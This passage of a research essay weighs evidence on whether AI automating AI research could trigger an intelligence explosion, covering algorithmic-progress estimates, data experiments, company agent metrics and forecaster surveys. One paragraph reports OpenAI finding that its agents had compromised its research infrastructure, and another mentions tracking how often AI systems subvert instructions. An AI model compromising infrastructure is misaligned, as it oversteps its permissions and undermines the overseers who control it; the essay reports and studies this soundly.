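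The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports this reply, since its contributors made training more than 20 times faster without increasing its scale, although they borrowed many of the early gains from published work. Ho is more sceptical, and asks why nobody has already found large gains at fixed compute if there are many ways to make them. "Nobody was looking" is a reasonable answer for small companies but a weaker one for large companies, which save a lot of money whenever a training run becomes cheaper.

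Forethought points out that scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, there might be far more to discover in an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP than in one that began at 10^27. Large gains are also easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

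An experiment could test the reply by asking some teams of AI agents to build the best possible model at 10^18 FLOP, and others to find methods whose advantage grows between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP. Experimenters would then measure both sets of discoveries at several scales. If the first group found large savings at its fixed budget, the historical pattern would be weak evidence about research on fixed compute.

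### Why the historical total may be wrong

Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain falls short of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to the size, training data and prediction error of published models, and assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year.

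Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that the quality of their methods affects how much compute and data they choose to use. Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same year, but one has better methods and needs only a tenth of the data. The statistical model has no information about the methods, so it estimates that extra data has almost no effect, and attributes to algorithms improvements that came from larger datasets. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the model underestimates algorithmic progress instead.

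Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be used with larger ones (a correlation of 0.5).

Some evidence suggests that the error makes progress look too fast. The exponent that describes how much extra data helps is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole difference, they overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a tripling every year would become growth of 13% a year. Whitfill treats this calculation as a first attempt because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, who led the original study, accepts that the objection could be devastating.

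An experimenter can remove this bias, which more records of the same kind would not do, by choosing which algorithm, dataset and compute budget go together. Experiments can also separate the effects of algorithms from those of data, which most historical estimates combine.

### Old and new algorithms on old and new data

Ho has another reason to doubt that algorithms alone improved so quickly. His own best guess of tenfold a year implies a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released at the end of 2024. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. He suspects that much of it came from better data, and much of the rest from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

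Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the strongest case that algorithmic progress comes mostly from data. Qwen3, an open model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, and Qwen3 from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tasks used to test models. He argues from experience rather than measurements, and proposed testing the claim by training both old and new algorithms on both old and new data, with the same compute.

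The simplest version has four conditions, which pair the old or new algorithms with the old or new data. Each condition's compute saving is measured relative to the old algorithms on the old data, which have a value of 1. If new algorithms alone save 2-fold, new data alone saves 3-fold and both together save 6-fold, the gains are independent. A combined saving of 10-fold would mean that new algorithms and new data increase each other's benefits, and a saving of 4-fold would mean that their benefits overlap.

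The Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports a larger version. Patel and Han chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on all 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset consisted of web pages recommended by Reddit users, and the latest was a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because prediction error on one dataset would favour models trained on similar text. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP.

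They found that newer data saved 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Both improvements together saved 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over the six years:

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | 15 |

In Patel and Han's results, the gains from recipe and data seem to overlap a good deal when measured in compute. If the savings were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, about three times the combined figure, although noisy scores could account for part of the gap. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the separate savings from algorithms multiplied to more than the combined saving, 21.7-fold compared with 7.9-fold.

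Because of this overlap, data's share of the credit depends on whether the developer improves the data or the recipe first. If the data comes first, it provides a 12-fold gain out of the total 15-fold, or 92% on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe comes first, improving the data then adds a gain of about 4-fold, or 52%. In either order, data accounts for more than half of the gain in this experiment.

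The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also estimates a small contribution from recipes. Apart from the well-tuned Transformer, it estimates that such improvements have added about 30% a year since 2018, compared with Patel and Han's figure of 24%.

### Why the answer may differ at the frontier

Experiments on small models probably overstate the value of filtering training data. Small models can store little, so they benefit when developers remove poor text. Larger models can learn from a mixture of good and bad text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that they have to train on the same pages many times. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

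Experiments on small models also understate the value of better architectures and training methods. Many of these improvements mattered because they kept very large runs from failing or made them fast enough to finish, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs that would have finished anyway. Both biases exaggerate the importance of data, so data may account for most of the progress at 10^19 FLOP but not at 10^26.

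However, Patel and Han did not test most of the data that Millidge had in mind, including synthetic data, examples written by experts, and the practice tasks that developers now use for reinforcement learning. Testing these could make data look more important. The results also depend on the choice of test questions. The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the 2019 web pages on these mostly multiple-choice tests, but would presumably do better on a coding test.

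Some apparent progress in data comes from compute that wasn't counted. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute, excluding the compute used to train the larger model. A company with fixed hardware can use distillation to reach its existing capabilities with less compute, but it needs another way to get a better model to distill from.

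If data does drive most progress, the effect on an intelligence explosion depends on where the data comes from. AI agents could speed up filtering, since they can train small models on different selections of data and keep the best selection. But most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it.

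A follow-up should repeat the four basic conditions at several scales, include synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and count the compute used to produce the data. It should also test the models on tasks that no developer targeted. If new data helps much less on those tasks, part of the measured progress comes from preparing for particular tests.

### What a ladder of smaller runs can show

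Testing a small-scale discovery at frontier scale would require training a frontier model at least twice, once with the change and once without it. The alternative is to do a series of progressively larger training runs and extrapolate the results to full scale.

The table below shows how the cost rises, assuming that an H100 chip costs $3.50 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The last column gives the ratio between the highest and lowest plausible savings for a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP, using the 25% uncertainty from Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers.

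| Largest run on the ladder | Cost of that run | Uncertainty about the saving at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | $24 | 140-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | $24,000 | 17-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2.4 million | 4-fold |
| 10^26 FLOP | $240 million | None from extrapolation |

A longer ladder would also allow a more accurate estimate of the slope, so the uncertainty should shrink faster than this. Patel and Han stopped at the first rung. A university could afford the second, and a well-funded research institute could afford the third, which would remove most of the guesswork about whether a gain grows, shrinks or stays constant as scale increases.

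The experimenter can also test the extrapolation by predicting the top rung's result from the lower rungs before running the top one. If predictions across two orders of magnitude are usually right, trusting a prediction across the next two is more reasonable.

Even a long ladder misses methods that do nothing until a model is large enough. A model learns from reinforcement learning on hard problems only if it sometimes solves them, so the method would look useless in a test on a tiny model. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large models better. A research team that drops every idea that fails on the smallest models would never find such algorithms. A ladder also can't reveal faults that appear only when a run is spread over tens of thousands of chips.

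The experiments so far have another weakness as evidence about fixed compute. Gundlach et al. and Patel and Han mostly tested improvements that developers later used in large models, so their experiments leave out most ideas that worked at small scale and then failed at large scale. These experiments can show how the value of successful ideas changes with scale, but not what fraction of small-scale discoveries succeed, which determines how many large-scale tests a company needs.

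To measure that fraction, an experimenter could collect 50 changes from speedrun records and the work of AI agents, each of which cut the cost of training a small model by at least 10%. The experimenter would first remeasure each gain at small scale, because some of the largest would turn out to be luck. Testing all 50 at 10^22 FLOP would then cost about $1.2 million, plus the cost of repeated runs of the unchanged model. If 40 still worked, small experiments would be a good substitute for larger ones, at least up to that scale. If only five did, most of the apparent gains from small experiments would be false leads, and a million AI researchers would produce them much faster than a fixed cluster could check them.

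## What AI companies measure inside their own research

Only the leading AI companies can see frontier research directly. They know what they spend on people, experiments and agents, how much compute each new model took, and which ideas still worked in the largest runs. Outsiders must estimate this from press reports and headcounts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish some internal figures. These cover the research that matters for an intelligence explosion, but none comes from a randomised experiment.

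### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI estimated how often agents complete researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
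|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates look low for a system that can supposedly do several days' work, but interns also get help with their work. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, gives two of these figures, and the rest are in OpenAI's own summary:

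| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Agents with a 46% success rate save less than 46% of the labour, because someone has to describe each task, check the result and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and describing and checking it takes 45 minutes. With a 23% success rate, delegating takes 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 3.1 hours on average, slightly more than doing the task by hand. At 46% it takes about 2.4 hours, a saving of 21%, and at 79% the saving is 54%. So agents could go from useless to helpful within a few months on some kinds of work while remaining useless on others.

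Companies that want to leave agents unsupervised need much higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that would take about 9 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's benchmark measures a task's length by how long skilled programmers take, and an expert in the relevant area might finish up to ten times faster. The rest suggests that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real research tasks hard.

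### Why the rate could rise without better agents

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. In the September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If these tasks fail more often than the others, the published success rates are too high, and the size of the error changed over the year if the share of uncertain outcomes did.

The bigger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents always complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If routine tasks rose from 22% of delegated tasks in March to 60% in October, the success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks did change, so better models and better choices about delegation could both have contributed. But OpenAI also reported in September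 that researchers were handing over more high-level work. If these tasks were harder than older ones of the same length, agents improved more than the figures show.

If OpenAI published monthly success rates for each kind of work, anyone could recalculate October's rate with March's mix. But researchers may still pick easier tasks within each kind. A better test would be to save a random sample of March's tasks, along with the code as it stood, and give them to October's agents. If those agents completed 40% of them, most of the rise would be real. OpenAI would have to make sure the newer agents had not seen the solutions in its code.

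### More agents and more experiments

Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than the agents' success rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* supplies the September figures below:

| Daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
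| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a person's eight-hour day costs $1,200. By October, the median researcher was using twice that much in agents per day at list prices, which probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI. For each researcher, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, up from 0.5.

None of this measures research output. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and the September report. That output is presumably text generated by agents, so the figure doesn't show that research became 124 times faster.

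The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to what we want to know. It was highest in August 2026, in records that begin in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. The experiments might also have become smaller. OpenAI could separate these explanations by publishing the number of experiments per unit of compute, their typical size, and how many led to a change in a frontier model.

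### Whether capabilities grew faster

OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured across the industry since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version.

Even if the scales were identical, the difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year would not show that agents had sped up algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency times training compute. A gain of 14 points a year then corresponds to 8.6 times as much effective compute, and 16.4 points to 12.5 times. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year in both cases, algorithmic efficiency grew 1.9-fold in the slower case and 2.8-fold in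 OpenAI's. But if OpenAI's training compute grew 6.5-fold, its algorithmic efficiency also grew only 1.9-fold, and the faster gain came entirely from additional training compute. OpenAI has not said which rate of compute growth is right.

OpenAI has also published its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Improvement accelerated steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

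The measure covers only a model's initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly over those almost three years through later stages of training. OpenAI also admits that it used little test data. Despite these limits, the curve would be one of the best available measures of algorithmic efficiency in initial training if OpenAI published the training compute behind each point.

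### What staff would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation how much they would sacrifice to avoid losing frontier coding agents for three months. At the median, they offered 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

We can turn these answers into a rough estimate of uplift by treating agents as extra research labour. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents multiply labour by 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67. That is within the 1.4 to 2 range from METR's survey, although both surveys rely on people's own judgement.

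It is tempting to read σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the comparison of 30% with 40%. The compute answer implies that 1.67 times the labour with 0.7 times the compute yields the same research effort as before. Putting this into the CES formula gives:

| σ | Weight on compute that fits both answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.64 |

The survey fits all three rows equally well. Calculating σ from it would require the exact weight on compute, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of that weight range from 0.59 to 0.75. The answers are also too imprecise to determine σ. With a weight of 0.64, the implied σ would be 1 rather than 2 if the median respondent had offered 25% of compute instead of 30%.

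Respondents also had to imagine situations that few can have seen, such as their team losing 40% of its staff. Agents run on compute, and it is unclear whether respondents counted that compute as part of their team's share. A team that gives up compute for three months can postpone its largest experiments and still use other teams' results, but a company that lost 30% of its compute could not use others' results in this way. The survey measures how much staff value their agents, but to estimate σ, OpenAI would need the three-question manager survey or, better, a trial with random budgets.

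### Anthropic's larger numbers

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, according to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Favaro and Clark reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues cite both figures and consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, which would fit the overestimates in METR's first trial. The line count also needs correcting, because if AI made the code for each completed change 1.2 to 2.6 times as long, as Kwa found among METR's developers, eight times as many lines would mean only three to seven times as many completed changes.

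Cunningham and colleagues also show that even a true fourfold gain in research productivity would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, this kind of acceleration requires each extra ECI point to raise productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefits of AI were still doubtful. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

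The 9% figure overstates the gain because it treats a rise in engineers' productivity as a rise in the productivity of all research. If compute is fixed, σ = 1 and labour has Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.33, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 58%, or about 3% per point. But both per-point figures are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so the latest few points could be worth much more than the first few.

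Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by how long people would have taken to do them. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. Like OpenAI's success rates, the share measures how much work agents do but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

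### What else companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some concern safety, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions and how much companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. Others would help measure acceleration, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its compute, and what share of its research budget goes to capital rather than people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses. For example, a company might cut its research staff because agents had replaced them or because it was short of money, and data on how the remaining researchers spend their time would help distinguish the two.

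Cunningham and colleagues start from the quantities in their model and ask for the data that would pin each one down:

| Data | What it would help to estimate | What outsiders know now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and so r | Uncertain estimates |
| Spending on people, experiments and running agents | Growth in research effort, and the weight of each input | Partial figures for people and experiments, nothing on agents |
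| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Growth in research labour | Mostly total headcount |
| Experiment compute by research area and year | How far compute limits research | A few estimates of the total |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution | Anecdotes |

The anecdotes in the last row come from OpenAI's interviews. Researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce important insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. A list of the 50 most valuable changes in each model, and who or what suggested each one, would be far more informative.

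Of the missing figures, the share of research spending that goes on running agents may matter most. Drawing on earlier work, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more agents. Multiplying that by agents' share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort, so agents would have to take up at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, but it has not given the starting share. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would leave OpenAI far below the threshold, while growth from 0.5% to 50% could bring it close.

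Spending shares are also harder to inflate than success rates. A company that spends a third of its budget on agents presumably believes they are worth the money, whatever its staff say in surveys. It could still be wrong, or be paying for benefits it expects later.

### Turning routine events into experiments

Companies often change which models their researchers can use and how much compute they get. If they made some of these changes at random, they could learn a lot with little extra effort.

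**Staggered releases.** A company could choose at random which teams get a new internal model first, as described earlier. Suppose team results vary as much as we assumed for the trial with random budgets, and half of that variation comes from lasting differences between teams, which we can adjust for using past records. Detecting a 20% gain would then take about 120 teams. A company with 30 teams could reach that number by pooling results from four releases. Cunningham and colleagues most need an estimate of the gain per ECI point, but they have almost no evidence for one.

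**Random agent budgets.** At OpenAI, the 90th-percentile researcher uses almost ten times as many agents, by value, as the median researcher. Comparing heavy users with typical ones would be misleading, because heavy users may have more ambitious projects or work that suits agents. When demand for agents exceeds supply, a company has to ration them anyway, and it could set budgets by lottery. The budgets must be low enough to restrict use. In October, a cap of $5,000 a day would have affected fewer than half of OpenAI's researchers. If the company also assigned experiment compute by lottery, it would have a version of the four-arm trial and could estimate σ.

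Outages are natural experiments that need no planning. Sometimes the agents go down while the cluster keeps running, so researchers lose AI labour but keep their compute, and sometimes the reverse happens. Records of many such outages would show how much each input matters in the short run. An outage of a few hours is weak evidence about the effect of a permanent change, because researchers can hold meetings or read papers and catch up the next day.

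OpenAI had two larger interruptions in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous cyber abilities. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

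Neither event shows what research would look like with less compute. The August figures imply that total compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%, because researchers moved it to other models. In July compute did fall, but staff were also rebuilding their workflows, so labour and compute changed together. OpenAI could still learn something by comparing the teams that depended most on reinforcement learning with those that hardly used it, and counting the useful improvements each group made in the following months.

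All of these designs need a better measure of output than lines of code or completed tasks. A company could count the improvements each team gets into a frontier model and weight each one by how much training compute it saves when someone else repeats the test. Improvements take months to reach a frontier model, so the company might also count ideas that pass a test at the next larger scale. Because teams share code, the company would have to credit each discovery to the team that made it rather than the teams that used it.

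### Secrecy, incentives and outside checks

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this to themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Competitors would learn even more from experiment budgets by research area, which would show them which ideas OpenAI considers promising. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. But totals offer limited protection when there are only a few major companies. With three, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

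Incentives could distort the numbers in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, so reports of large productivity gains help advertise their products. A company that fears regulation may prefer to play down how much of its research AI does. Not all of OpenAI's leaders seem to want the acceleration to look harmless. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in the same weekend that OpenAI published its first report. But a company that chooses its own metrics can stop publishing any that become embarrassing, and trends are hard to follow when it revises its methods. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology between September and November. Fixing the definitions in advance, and reporting old and new versions side by side after a change, would reduce both problems.

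METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is the most substantial outside check so far. METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

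According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that much of the acceleration comes from faster growth in spending and other inputs. A rough calculation shows this is plausible. In the Jones equation with λ = 1, the growth rate rises 1.9-fold if research effort is 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, by Ho and Whitfill's figures. If a company on that path instead expanded its effort sixfold in one year (about 1.9 × 3.2), it would see the same acceleration without any help from AI. Outsiders can't tell whether AI or faster input growth better explains the acceleration unless Anthropic reveals how fast its staff, compute and agent use grew.

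Some checks would expose few secrets. An auditor bound by confidentiality could draw 200 of OpenAI's delegated tasks at random and ask independent researchers to judge whether the agents succeeded. If they found a success rate of 46%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, small enough to rule out March's success rate of 23%. The auditor could publish the overall rate without disclosing the tasks.

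## Which results should change whose mind

Cunningham and colleagues combine most of the quantities in this debate into one condition. If hardware and human staff stay fixed, AI progress keeps speeding up when

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the September 2026 version of their paper, they fill in the terms like this:

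- The returns to research, r, are about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 × ln 2).
- The response of research effort to capability is unknown. Call it x, the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point.

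So progress accelerates only if 1 × x × 6.5 exceeds 1, which requires x to be above about 0.15, or 15% per point. At that value, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency are just enough to double research effort, so with r at 1 progress continues at a constant pace.

The best available clue to x is the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over 16 ECI points, that gain is about 9% per point. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what an acceleration requires.

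Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. A trial comparing those two models could hardly detect this. If tasks vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, the trial would need about 2,700 tasks to tell a gain of 9% per point from one of 15%. With models six points apart, the predicted gains are 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold, and about 75 tasks would be enough to tell them apart. That trial would still measure speed on tasks, which is only part of research effort.

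### How much depends on guesses

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Assumption | r | Response of capability to efficiency | x needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling | 0.63 | 6.5 | 24% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| Agents take 10% of research spending, and their use grows 100-fold every six months | 0.58 | 6.5 | 27% |
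| Better algorithms help half as much when training compute is fixed | 1 | 3.25 | 31% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, x needs to be only 7%, so Anthropic's 9% would be more than enough. But if compute is fixed and σ = 1, that 9% shrinks to about 3%, which is below every threshold in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues left agents out of their estimate of how fast research effort is growing because nobody outside the companies knows agents' share of spending. If agents were already a tenth of the budget, the 100-fold growth that OpenAI reported would mean that total effort was growing much faster than threefold a year and each unit of effort was producing less than the original figures imply. This assumes that efficiency still only triples each year, an estimate from 2024. Faster progress since then would raise r again.

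The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Using it for algorithms assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency is as useful as ten times the training compute. That assumption fails on fixed hardware if many methods help only in larger runs.

Chan and colleagues say productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite this calculation, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a version of it in which revenue from AI pays for more compute and data. In that version, a software feedback loop too weak to cause an acceleration by itself could still contribute to one.

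### What forecasters expected

General expert opinion does not narrow the range much. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey with more precise questions (METR, 2025). METR asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) about a threefold acceleration by 2029. Specifically, they were asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

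That target is hard to reach because effective compute includes hardware as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, algorithms would have to improve nearly six times as fast as usual to triple the overall pace of growth in effective compute.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain milestones:

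| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some far more sceptical |

If we treat each median as one person's opinion, success on month-long projects multiplies the superforecasters' odds by about 2.5 and leaves the experts' odds almost unchanged. RE-Bench scores had little effect because many participants already expected AI to pass that test by 2027. Someone who gives a result a 90% chance of happening cannot raise another forecast from 20% to more than about 22% when it does without contradicting their earlier estimates. The same person might have to change that forecast a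 lot if AI failed the test.

The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so no experiment on AI R&D is likely to close it. METR considers all of these results only suggestive because the sample was small.

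Nobody appears to have asked a larger panel the same question, but newer surveys cover related milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the report, that meant solving five of 15 problems, so the result was less dramatic than it sounds.

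The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the same panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. For eight-hour tasks, the median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

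The panel's broader expectations about AI changed slowly over the same period. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters rated it again in spring 2026. The average rose slightly in both groups, but 74% of participants were within one level of their earlier answer.

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may not have underestimated the chance of an intelligence explosion. Scores can rise quickly because companies spend more on compute, even if AI isn't speeding up research at all.

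### The evidence researchers ask for

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and often asked them what would change their minds. Eight mentioned coding ability or the length of tasks that AI can complete. Five wanted a demonstration, such as AI discovering a new algorithm or winning a mathematics competition. Three mentioned productivity gains, and one of them suggested waiting until AI made researchers ten times as productive.

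AI systems have since passed some of these milestones. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and one had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The disagreement continues, partly because these milestones show what AI can do, not how much it speeds up research. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the interviews, but none of the most common milestones would show how tight that constraint is.

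Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some of this difference may come from who joins each group and what their colleagues reward. One participant said that academics risk looking like crackpots if they raise the idea of an explosion, and others pointed out that companies have investors to impress. A trial that only one group runs might therefore fail to persuade the other. The interviewees are not a representative sample, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

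### Reading a noisy result

Suppose someone thinks σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. A trial multiplies research labour by ten and leaves experiment compute unchanged. With equal weights on the two inputs and no crowding, output should rise 1.82-fold if σ is 0.5 and 3.16-fold if σ is 1. In the trial, output rises 2.2-fold.

The natural logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79, which is 0.19 from the first prediction and 0.36 from the second. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, the result favours σ = 0.5 by

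exp[(0.36² − 0.19²) ÷ 2s²] to 1

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on s. The numbers of teams below assume that teams vary as much as in the earlier calculations for the four-arm trial, and the odds use unrounded logarithms:

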